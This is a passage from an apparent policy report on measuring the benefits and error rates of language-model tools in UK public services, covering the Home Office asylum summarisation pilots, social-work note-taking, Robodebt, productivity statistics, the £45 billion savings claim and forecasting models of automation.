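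### How often officials get it wrong

Researchers often lack a good estimate of officials' error rate to compare with a model's. *Judge AI* (2026) points out that many studies of legal tasks compare models with research assistants or students, and that it is unclear how those groups compare with experienced decision-makers.

Asylum decisions in Britain are an exception. Home Office specialists mark a sample of decisions against a rubric, and *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives the results for 3,040 decisions in the year to October 2025:

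| Score | Rule | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few minor errors | 39% |
| 2 | More minor errors | 15% |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| 4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| 5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

The Home Office counts scores of 1 and 2 as satisfactory, so 54% of decisions passed, against a target of 75%. Its own analysis of the same period gives 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

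Even the 6% is a matter of opinion, because markers see only the file and nobody can know for certain what would have happened to a claimant sent home. It also depends on who is marking and what they look for. When the Home Office's Chief Casework Team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum, it found that 37 contained too little evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Tuckett cautions that this was one limited exercise, and a grant based on little evidence may still be right. But a model with a 10% error rate would compare badly with the 6% and very well with the 79% that the Chief Casework Team found.

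The markers are fallible too. Senior caseworkers carry out second checks on the specialists' work, and in the same year they found only 38% of the decisions they assessed to be satisfactory. They may have looked at a different mix of cases, and several units skipped these checks. An audit is useful for this kind of problem because auditors look at whether the checks took place as well as at their results. Audits can also be weak, as when the Home Office's internal assurance team raised its rating of the units' first-line checks from "limited" to "moderate" without taking the quality scores into account.

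The human baseline also changes over time, so a tool that matched Home Office staff in 2025 would have done worse than those working in 2020. Between July 2019 and December 2020, decisions came close to the 75% target and sometimes met it. The Home Office then recruited hundreds of decision-makers quickly without testing them for the skills the job needs.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeal results are public and come from independent judges, but the error rate they suggest depends on whether it is calculated from appeals heard or from all initial decisions. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that between April and June 2026, claimants won 60% of the benefit appeals that reached a hearing. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, they won 67%. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, shows that tribunal hearings overturned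 only 3% of the initial decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025.

Both figures are right, because most people never reach a hearing. Those who do tend to have stronger cases or more determination, so 67% is far too high as an error rate for all decisions. The 3% is probably too low, since some people with good cases give up. It also leaves out decisions the department corrected before the hearing, as it did in 19% of appeals lodged.

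Early corrections matter even more in asylum cases. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* says that 26,067 asylum appeals ended in 2025. Judges decided 14,117 of them and allowed 39.5%, or about 5,600. About 8,100 more, 31% of the total, were withdrawn, the vast majority because the Home Office withdrew its own refusal. So up to about half of the appeals ended with the refusal overturned or withdrawn, although the Home Office may have refused some of those people again.

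Nobody appeals against being granted asylum, so appeals can't reveal wrong grants. Appeals also took an average of 72 weeks to clear in spring 2026. An evaluator who relied on them to judge a tool introduced that April would have to wait until about autumn 2027.

Complaints arrive sooner but are weaker evidence of whether decisions are right. DWP publishes how many complaints each part of its business receives and upholds, with the reasons. People can complain only about faults they can see, such as a long delay, so a claimant who doesn't know that a model summarised their interview can't complain about the summary.

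### Net time saved

In the example of the parent's letter, every draft needed the same four minutes of correction. In practice most drafts need little and a few need a lot, so the formula uses an average:

net time saved = B − (M + C + p × R)

B is the baseline time, M the time spent producing the draft with the model, C the time spent checking it, p the share of drafts that need rework, and R the time each rework takes. Suppose a draft that takes 60 minutes by hand takes 20 with the model and 15 to check, and one draft in ten needs 45 minutes of rework:

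60 − (20 + 15 + 0.1 × 45) = 20.5 minutes

A trial that timed only the drafting would report 40 minutes, nearly twice as much.

A model that never needed rework would add just 4.5 minutes to the saving, while halving the checking would add 7.5. An official under pressure to save time will therefore be tempted to check less, which lets more errors through. The formula has to count those too:

adjusted saving = net time saved − (extra errors missed per draft × harm per error)

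Suppose one in 100 drafts written without the model goes out with a serious error, and two in 100 written with it do. If each error takes ten hours of staff time to put right, the model's saving falls from 20.5 minutes per draft to 14.5. If each takes 50 hours, using the model adds 9.5 minutes per draft. The model saves time only if an error takes less than about 34 hours to put right.

When there are several kinds of error, the evaluator adds a term for each, with a small weight for a clumsy sentence and a large one for a wrong refusal. Some harms, such as returning a refugee to danger, cannot sensibly be converted into minutes, and for these a department would do better to set a maximum error rate.

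### The asylum pilots

The Home Office has tested two tools on decisions of this kind. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the government's information about conditions in a claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots of both tools, which ran between May and December 2024. Each pilot used two decision-making units that were available to take part, and compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't.

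| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Reported saving per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

Judging by the percentage, the summaries cut the time spent reviewing a transcript from about 72 minutes to 49. Policy search saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Staff logged the information themselves, so the savings share some of the weaknesses of self-reports, but the comparison groups make them better evidence than a survey of users.

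The 23 minutes overstates the net saving. Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without the tool, so the average saving over all cases is nearer 0.91 × 23 ≈ 21 minutes, before subtracting the specialists' time. If a specialist took 21 minutes to check a summary against a long transcript, the tool would save no time overall.

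The Home Office checked a sample of decisions, found similar quality with and without each tool, and concluded that the tools had not affected quality. The pilots were too small to support that conclusion. Detecting a doubling of wrong decisions from 6% to 12% takes about 16 × 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 360 marked decisions in each group, using the sample-size rule for time savings with p(1 − p) in place of the squared standard deviation. Neither pilot logged that many decisions in either group, and the Home Office marked only a sample of them.

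The pilots also left several things unmeasured:

- Whether decision-makers would have noticed a faulty summary, because the specialists had removed the faulty ones first.
- How accurate the policy search was. Users said it gave sufficient information for 82% of queries, but a user who doesn't know the policy can't easily tell.
- Whether the tools affected some groups of claimants differently, beyond a few simple comparisons.
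- Whether the savings would justify the cost.

Ministers and campaigners have both quoted the survey finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, for example in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026), and *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). Only 26 people answered the survey, so 23% is about six people.

### After the pilots

All asylum decision-makers got the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both use GPT-4o, as did the Central Bank of Ireland's tool. The group campaigns against the tools, but its figures come largely from the government's answers to members of Parliament and freedom of information requests.

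Specialists no longer read every summary. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, about 0.3% of the roughly 70,000 cases that Open Rights Group estimates were processed in that time. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed an initial assessment. Specialists then reassessed 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. If the sample was random, the share of all summaries that would fail both checks is probably between 10% and 20%.

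This is higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the standard has changed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that a live summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score there doesn't fail the summary. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. So the live test, as written, is more lenient about omissions, yet summaries fail it more often.

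For the policy search, the minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing had ceased.

The Home Office's main safeguard is the decision-maker. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires them to check the summary against the transcript, and Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript. Illingworth slightly overstates this, since a good summary could help someone read the transcript faster. But the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, and the Home Office has not shown that the shorter review is as careful.

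### Notes in social work

Social workers have quickly taken up AI note-taking tools, which transcribe conversations and often draft the case notes as well. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that one of these tools was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. It also describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, across 17 authorities.

The social workers in the study were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and many said the tools freed up time. But the time they spent checking each output ranged from a few minutes to hours, and in the net time formula this determines whether the tools save time. If a note takes an hour by hand, checking the model's version for five minutes saves most of the hour, while checking it for two hours loses at least an hour.

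The errors they caught ranged from gibberish in place of names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. A false report like that could stay on a person's file for years and influence decisions by people who were not at the meeting. The study doesn't give an error rate, and Parker says that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England on their attitudes to automated and manual notes, with and without human review, but did not measure the accuracy of the notes.

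Parker also accepts that the tools may write notes as good as, or better than, those of an overstretched social worker. A council could test this fairly easily by recording some meetings with consent, having the social worker and the tool each write a note, and asking a third person to mark both against the recording. Few other administrative tasks leave such a complete record to check the work against.

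### Do people catch the errors?

A tool's safety depends on the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 15% of summaries are faulty and decision-makers notice 70% of the faults, 4.5% of cases go ahead on a summary with an unnoticed fault. Not all of those cases would end in a wrong decision.

No published trial of official casework appears to have measured the share of a language model's errors that officials catch. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), where people made a guess, saw a language model's guess and could then change their own. They moved towards the model's answer, though less strongly when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve. Those who saw the model's answer without its arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also saw the arguments did better when the model was wrong.

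Caseworkers know their subject and may do better than this, but asylum decision-makers typically leave after about 11 months, so many have little experience. It doesn't help that the summaries have no references to the transcript. The designers left these out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved.

Reports from staff can't replace a test. Illingworth notes that decision-makers sent seven reports about summaries to the Home Office's feedback inbox in four months. If specialists would fail even 10% of 10,000 summaries, there would have been a thousand to report. Staff may well have noticed many faults and carried on with the case without reporting them.

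A better test is to plant known errors. The Home Office could have kept the faulty summaries that specialists removed from its pilot, mixed them with good ones, given them to decision-makers on closed cases, and counted how many of the faulty summaries the decision-makers caught.

### Robodebt

An official who misunderstands a rule gets only their own cases wrong, but a computer system that applies the rule incorrectly gets everybody's wrong. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used data matching and automated decisions, not a language model, to recover benefit overpayments.

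According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Where the two differed, it automatically raised a debt. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. The student correctly reports no income while on benefits, but the yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights.

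An expert who advised the later inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method in effect assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for many claimants, especially students. The scheme treated like cases alike, so it would have passed a check that measured only consistency.

*Accountability and justice* puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Information Age counts 526,000 people who received debt notices. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Robodebt was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The inquiry called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

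Language models fail less uniformly than Robodebt, which applied one wrong formula to everyone. But a single model now summarises interviews for the whole British asylum system, so any fault it has with, say, one country's place names will recur in every case from that country. Random checks are bad at finding such faults. If a fault affected one summary in 200, a random sample of 203 would have about a 36% chance of missing it, while 350 of 70,000 claimants would be affected. To find it, specialists would have to select and check enough cases from each country.

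## Turning minutes saved into output and money

Time saved at a desk benefits the public only if it leads to more output or lower spending. For output to rise, an official has to use the tool, still save time after checking the result, and spend that time on work that adds to what the office delivers. For the department to save money, its spending must also fall. Some of the gain usually disappears at each step, so the final gain tends to be much smaller than the time saving reported in a trial.

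### One benefit office

Suppose 100 officials decide benefit claims, and each claim takes an hour. All of them have a licence, 60 use it, and each user saves 20 minutes a day after checking. They spend half of that time on more claims and the rest on training, email and longer conversations with claimants:

extra work on claims = 60 × 20 × 0.5 = 600 minutes a day, or 10 claims

If the office used to decide 500 claims a day, its output has risen by 2%. Each user could truthfully report in a survey that they save 20 minutes, or 4.5% of a 7.4-hour day.

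The effect of the 2% gain on claimants depends on how many claims come in. If 505 arrive each day, the queue used to grow by five a day and now shrinks by five. If only 500 arrive and there is no backlog, the office could manage with two fewer officials. But the saving is spread across 60 people at 20 minutes each, so no particular official has become unnecessary. To save money, the department would have to wait for two people to leave and not replace them. If most claims are waiting for a medical report, the time saved may not lead to more decisions.

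### What staff do with the time

Government trials have mostly used interviews, like those at the Department for Business and Trade, to find out what staff did with the time they saved. Nobody measured how many of the saved hours went to each activity.

In a survey of 3,362 public sector workers by Esnaashari and colleagues, 67% of generative AI users said that it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. That time could lead to better policy advice, or it could only make the work more pleasant.

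Saved time can become output when managers ask for more work, so their expectations are a useful clue. Overall, 29% of AI users said that AI had increased what was expected of them, but the share varied widely by region. It was more than half in South Africa and less than 20% in the UK, the EU and the USA. South Africans made up about 31% of the AI users in the sample, which raises the overall figure considerably.

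Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that higher demands may be absorbing the time saved. They warn that output figures alone would then overstate the benefits, because staff would be working harder as well as faster. This explanation fits South Africa better than Britain, where most users have not noticed a rise in expectations. The sample also provides little evidence about government offices, because education and healthcare workers made up 54% of it and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce.

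*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, which do not depend on workers' memory. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including office clerks and teachers. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working time, or about 12 minutes of a 7.4-hour day. Yet the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

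This is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not change people's hours or earnings. It is weaker evidence about output, because the records would not show whether someone did more work in the same hours for the same pay. This is a particular problem in government, where pay scales mean that a faster official usually earns no more than a slower colleague.

### How statisticians measure public services

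Statisticians can measure a company's output by its sales, adjusted for price changes, but a benefit decision has no price. National statisticians therefore used to assume that a public service's output grew exactly as fast as its inputs, meaning staff, purchases, and wear on buildings and equipment. Productivity is output divided by inputs, so under this assumption measured productivity could never change.

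Suppose 100 officials write 1,000 policy briefings a year, and a new tool lets 90 officials write the same number. Those officials are 11% more productive, but under the convention, output has fallen by 10% and productivity is unchanged. If the department keeps all 100 officials and they write 1,100 briefings, the statistics show no change. Buying licences for the tool does count as extra output, because it is extra spending.

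International guidelines recommended in 1993 that countries measure the output of public services directly. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023), Britain was among the first to do so, and the approach it introduced around 1998 covered about two thirds of public service output. The share has not grown since, as far as the figures are comparable. The Office for National Statistics measured 61.9% of output directly in its estimates for 2023, the latest year available.

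The direct method counts activities and weights each one by its cost. If an office decides 1,000 simple claims at £50 each and 100 complex ones at £300 each, its weighted output is £80,000. If it decides 120 complex claims and the same number of simple ones the next year, output rises 7.5% to £86,000. If its inputs grew by 2%, productivity rose by about 5.4% (1.075 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.054). ONS also adjusts output for quality where it has suitable data.

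In 2023 the chancellor asked the National Statistician, Ian Diamond, to review these methods. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the services that still relied on the old convention when the review began included benefit administration, policing, immigration and defence. So did a large group called "other", which then included tax administration. Benefit and tax administration have since moved to direct measures, as has about half of police output.

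The remaining gap covers much of the work that language models are best at. ONS still sets output equal to inputs for immigration and for the "other" group, which includes the central machinery of government and accounts for 16.1% of public service spending. The table shows what that means for a tool that saves officials time:

| Work | How ONS measures output | When a time saving would raise measured productivity |
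|---|---|---|
| General government administration | Equal to inputs | Never |
| Immigration and asylum | Equal to inputs | Never |
| Benefit administration | Claims and caseload, adjusted for fraud and error | When the same staff handle more claims, or fewer staff handle the same number |
| Tax administration | Number of taxpayers and registered traders, adjusted for unpaid tax | When the tax authority spends less or collects more of the tax owed |

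If the Home Office's AI summaries let its staff decide twice as many asylum claims, national productivity figures for immigration would not change. If the tax authority answered every letter a week sooner, that would not appear in productivity figures either, because ONS counts taxpayers rather than replies.

The benefit figures are the best place to look for an effect, but their quality adjustment is mild. ONS adds the shares of benefit money overpaid and underpaid to get an error rate, then subtracts it from 100%. If the error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the share paid correctly would fall from 96% to 92%, which would lower measured output by about 4%. A tool that let the same staff handle 10% more claims while doubling the error rate would therefore still raise measured productivity by about 5%. The error rate also includes fraud and claimants' mistakes, as well as officials' errors.

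Productivity can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to language models. In a slide, APSE, a British association for council services, cites ONS figures showing productivity in benefit administration 18.1% above its 2019 level, and attributes the rise to Universal Credit, which replaced several older benefits. Productivity in tax administration was 7.8% below its 2019 level. The slide dates the figures 2019 to 2024, but the ONS release it cites ends in 2023, before the large Copilot trials. ONS publishes annual figures about two years late, and its faster quarterly series leaves out quality.

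### What a licence has to save

A department doesn't have to wait for national statistics to judge whether a tool is worth its price. The break-even point is the net saving per licence holder at which the value of the time equals the cost:

break-even minutes a day = yearly cost ÷ (222 working days × pay per minute × share of saved time put to good use)

The Civil Service figures from Ledingham and colleagues imply an average salary of about £42,900, or 43.5p per working minute. As an illustration, suppose a licence costs £20 a month and each user needs £100 of technical support a year and a day of training in the first year. The training day costs £193 in staff time, so the first-year cost per user is £240 + £100 + £193 = £533.

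The break-even point is 5.5 minutes saved a day if officials put all the saved time to good use, and 22 minutes if they use a quarter of it well.

These are net minutes, averaged over everyone with a licence, including people who never open the tool. In the parent's letter example, drafting was 29 minutes faster, but checking and correction reduced the saving to 15. At that ratio, users would have to speed up their drafting by about 11 minutes a day in the first case and 43 in the second. The savings reported in British trials comfortably meet the lower requirement, but most would not meet the higher one. The result therefore depends much more on how the saved time is used than on the price of the licence.

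A cash saving is even harder to achieve. With 1,000 licences, the department pays £340,000 a year for software and support, about the salaries of eight average officials, or fewer than eight if employers' pension contributions are included. If everybody keeps their job and nothing else in the budget falls, the department spends £340,000 a year more, even if the officials do much better work.

### The £45 billion

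The largest official claim about savings covers the whole public sector. In its *State of digital government review* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that full digitisation could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4% to 7% of public sector spending. The government's press release blamed old technology for the lost savings and said the money would pay for every primary school in the country for a year.

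In April 2025 the government gave Parliament a breakdown of the total, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Automating routine tasks accounts for £36 billion, moving services online for £4 billion and reducing fraud for £6 billion. These add up to £46 billion, which presumably differs from the total because of rounding.

Nobody has published how much of this depends on AI. The £36 billion is about 78% of the total, but it also covers simplifying processes, which may need no AI. Verdict quotes the review as listing "process simplification" and "AI-driven automation of manual tasks" as separate sources of savings. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that the minister responsible, Feryal Clark, estimated in a letter that AI could cut current baseline spending by 31%. AI therefore probably accounts for a large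 part of the £36 billion, though not necessarily most of it.

The estimate scaled up an internal analysis of part of the public sector to cover the rest. The answer to Parliament describes the original analysis as covering the Civil Service, while Clark's letter also mentions the NHS and the police. Either way, the estimate assumes that the results for the bodies studied also apply to councils, schools and the rest of the public sector. It ranged from a cautious £36 billion to £72 billion, and Clark gave no date for the savings.

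The trials allow a rough check of the £36 billion figure. Britain has nearly six million public employees. If they all earned the Civil Service average, their pay would total about £257 billion a year, and £36 billion would be 14% of it. To save that much, every public employee, including nurses and teachers, would have to save about an hour a day. The civil servants in the cross-government Copilot trial, who were mostly office workers, reported saving 26 minutes a day.

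The comparison is crude. Counting employers' pension and tax costs would reduce the hour to perhaps 45 minutes, and some of the £36 billion may come from spending on things other than staff. Agents might also save far more time than an office assistant does. Still, the trials so far don't come close to supporting the figure.

#### Is it money?

Much of the £45 billion may never reduce what departments spend. The government said in April 2025 that it expected "a sizable proportion" to be cashable, meaning that departments could spend less. A month later, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, it said that the total includes both cash savings and other benefits, and declined to break the total down by type of benefit or by department.

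The Treasury has avoided relying on the £45 billion estimate. When a peer asked whether the savings were in the spring 2025 forecasts, the minister called them "long-term potential benefits" in a reply also on Parallel Parliament, and left the fiscal judgement to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records a later question about why the £45 billion was missing from that year's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, and the Treasury again described it as a long-term estimate. Departments did have to deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29, from all sources.

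The government's 2025 plan for AI said that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told an MP in October 2026 that this figure came from a 2023 report commissioned by Google. The government's own newer estimate is lower, at £55 billion to £140 billion, with a central figure of £120 billion, and the minister called these estimates "hugely uncertain". They measure growth in the whole economy, not savings for government, so they can't be added to the £45 billion.

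### Questions from auditors and Parliament

In a 2024 report, the National Audit Office, which audits central government, described the government's hopes for large gains from AI. According to the National Statistician's review, published a year later by the UK Statistics Authority, there was still no unified view of whether those gains were feasible or what they would cost.

Laura Gilbert, who used to lead the government's AI work, told a House of Commons committee in March 2025 that the method behind the £45 billion savings estimate was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". According to Computer Weekly, Gilbert reasoned that some tasks offer easy savings early on, but the rest of the savings depend on many projects that might each take 18 months to save 1%, using people who could be doing something more useful. Gilbert did not expect that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45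 billion had been saved.

The same committee was blunter in June 2026. According to *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of its report, the committee named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported £45 billion estimate as its example. It also found that departments disclose too little about the £26 billion a year they spend on digital technology. Nobody can calculate a net saving without knowing the cost.

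The chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money, questioned the 26-minute figure in *AI efficiencies* (2026), a March letter to the head of the Cabinet Office. The chair called the figure "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it, which the Government Digital Service's published method explains. The chair's more important questions were how the time saved would turn into benefits and whether those would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

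Departments have been slow to provide the evidence. The committee made recommendations in an earlier report on AI in government, but in May 2026 the science department postponed most of the deadlines to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* asks the chancellor to publish as much detail on savings as the previous government did.

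### Looking for a change in 2026

The closest thing to a measured change in output comes from software. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) summarises a May 2026 letter saying that AI coding tools did nine months of work in four weeks at Defra. Taken literally, that is nearly ten times faster.

The four weeks were presumably recorded, but the nine months must be an estimate of how long the work would have taken, so it has the same weakness as a self-reported time saving, on a larger scale. The comparison also covers only one project, which a department is more likely to mention to Parliament if it went well. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by a bad estimate alone, so the time probably did fall a great deal. It would be useful to know whether Defra spent less or used the eight months saved to fix other systems.

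No published case from 2026 appears to show a British department deciding more claims or employing fewer people because of a language model. The Civil Service has advertised relatively fewer posts in its more exposed jobs, but that trend began before ChatGPT existed. A gain might also be hard to see. The saving in the benefit office above was worth 2% of output, which an ordinary change in the number or difficulty of claims could easily hide.

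Better records of staff time would help. In November 2025 the Cabinet Office declined to introduce a central policy for tracking civil servants' time, arguing that departments' existing reporting was enough, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Cabinet Office to the Chair* (2025). Without one, a department could still count the cases decided per official during a staggered roll-out.

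## Forecasting which state functions will be automated

The number of cases an office decides per official measures what a tool has achieved so far. A forecast for a whole state function, such as deciding benefit claims, has to go beyond these past results, but most of the available evidence concerns single tasks. The tasks in a function depend on one another, so a forecaster needs to know how they are connected as well as how many a model can do.

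### One benefit claim in seven steps

Take the benefit office in which each claim takes an official an hour. The hour might divide up like this (all the minutes are invented):

| Step | Minutes now | Minutes left with a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | 5 | 0 |
| Check identity and documents | 10 | 5 |
| Chase missing evidence | 15 | 12 |
| Work out income and apply the rules | 10 | 2 |
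| Settle points that need judgement | 10 | 10 |
| Write the decision letter | 5 | 1 |
| Set up the payment and update the record | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |

The model nearly eliminates the work on four of the seven steps, but the claim still takes half an hour. Chasing evidence and exercising judgement account for 22 of the remaining 30 minutes, so however good the model gets at the other steps, the claim will take at least 22. If a model can remove a share s of the time, then:

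largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is at most 38 ÷ 60, or 63%, so the same staff could decide at most 2.7 times as many claims. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. Automating the last steps raises the limit far more than automating the early ones. Raising s from 50% to 60% lifts it from 2 to 2.5, while raising s from 80% to 90% lifts it from 5 to 10.

The formula assumes that officials can move freely between steps, but often each step has its own team. Suppose the evidence team can handle 550 claims a day, the decision-makers 500 and the payments team 700. The office can then complete 500 claims a day. A tool that doubles the decision-makers' capacity raises output only to 550, because the evidence team is now the bottleneck. Economists call this weak-link or Leontief production. A trial that measured only the decision-makers would find a gain of 100%, although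 the office completes just 10% more claims.

Errors also accumulate along the way. In the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one failed step makes the whole process fail, as *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains. The chance of a correct decision is then the product of the chances for each step:

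chance that the claim is right = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₇

Seven steps that are each 99% reliable produce a correct claim 93% of the time. If each step is 95% reliable, the figure is 70%. If six steps are 99% reliable and one is 80% reliable, it is 75%, and most of the possible improvement would come from fixing that one step.

Most real offices are somewhere between a strict weak link and work in which one task can make up for another. Economists describe the range with a single formula. For two kinds of work, A and B, that matter equally:

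output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily more of A makes up for less of B. Suppose AI multiplies A by ten and leaves B alone. If the two can replace each other perfectly (ρ = 1), output rises to 5.5 times its original level. If ρ is −1, it rises to 1.8 times, and with a strict weak link it doesn't rise at all. Nobody has estimated ρ for a benefit office, though the increase in output depends more on ρ than on how good the model is.

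*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, uses a single value of ρ that stays constant over time, a choice its documentation describes as quite simplified. It also leaves out rules that could stop AI from doing the work of lawyers or judges. This omission is serious for a forecast about government, because much of the work consists of decisions that the law assigns to a particular person or office.

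### Why the order of the steps matters

Counting the steps a model can do doesn't account for their order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain, and a person checks only the result of the last one, however long the chain is.

Take a simple claim with no points of judgement. Three steps follow one another directly: applying the rules, writing the letter and setting up the payment. They take 20 minutes by hand. Assume that AI gets each step right 95% of the time, that a check takes four minutes and catches every error, and that an official redoes failed work by hand:

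checking each step: 3 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 13 minutes

checking once at the end: 4 + (1 − 0.95³) × 20 ≈ 7 minutes

If a judgement is needed between the rules and the letter, the chain splits in two, and the same three steps take about 9.5 minutes plus the time for the judgement. So two functions with the same exposure can gain quite different amounts.

Demirer and colleagues found in records of how people use Claude that AI carried out neighbouring steps of a workflow far more often than chance would produce. Workflows in which the steps exposed to AI were scattered also used AI for a smaller share of their steps. For most occupations, a language model had to guess the order of the tasks, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. None of this evidence is specific to government offices.

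The model assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no more effort than checking a short one, which fits casework badly. A benefit letter can be clear, polite and consistent while the income figure behind it is wrong, and an official has to check the payslips to be sure. If checking time grows with the length of the chain, much of the gain disappears.

The model also implies that progress may come in jumps. Small improvements in AI change little until it can do longer chains of steps reliably enough to be worthwhile, and then the firm reorganises many steps at once. If so, the small gains in the 2024 trials are a poor guide to what happens after that point, though they don't show that it is near.

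### The forecast as a calculation

A rough forecast for a function multiplies four shares:

gain in output = exposed share × share used × share left after checking × share turned into output

The 0.36 below is the exposure of the average Civil Service role that Ledingham and colleagues estimated. The other inputs are illustrative:

0.36 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.054, or about 5%

The formula treats the exposure score as a share of time, which is another approximation. It also ignores bottlenecks, so the result is what the function could gain without them.

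The next table lists a low and a high value for each input and the forecast at each value, with the other three inputs held at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast at low | Forecast at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Share used | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Share left after checking | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
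| Share turned into output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The exposure range runs from the lowest to the highest of the scores that eight models gave Civil Service tasks. The low value for use matches the share of licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade who opened Copilot on a given day. The other ranges are guesses.

The share of saved time that becomes output adds the most uncertainty to the result, and no government trial has measured this share. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a 10% change in any of them changes the result by 10%, so the input with the largest uncertainty relative to its size matters most. Exposure scores, which researchers have spent years refining, matter least here.

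The forecast is 0.4% with every input at its low value and 24% with every input at its high value. Both results are unlikely if the inputs vary independently. If each range covers 90% of cases and the logarithm of each input is normally distributed, the combined forecast has a 90% chance of falling between about 1% and 9%.

But the inputs may well rise together, because a much better model does more of the work, needs less checking and attracts more users. Raising exposure alone to 0.7 gives 10.5%, while raising the four shares to 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gives 35%. Anyone forecasting fast change therefore has to argue that all four will rise.

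### How long a task can models finish?

Forecasters who expect fast change often start from the time horizon, a measure from METR, the non-profit that ran the experiments on software developers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is predicted to finish with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so an eight-hour horizon does not measure how long the model works.

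METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

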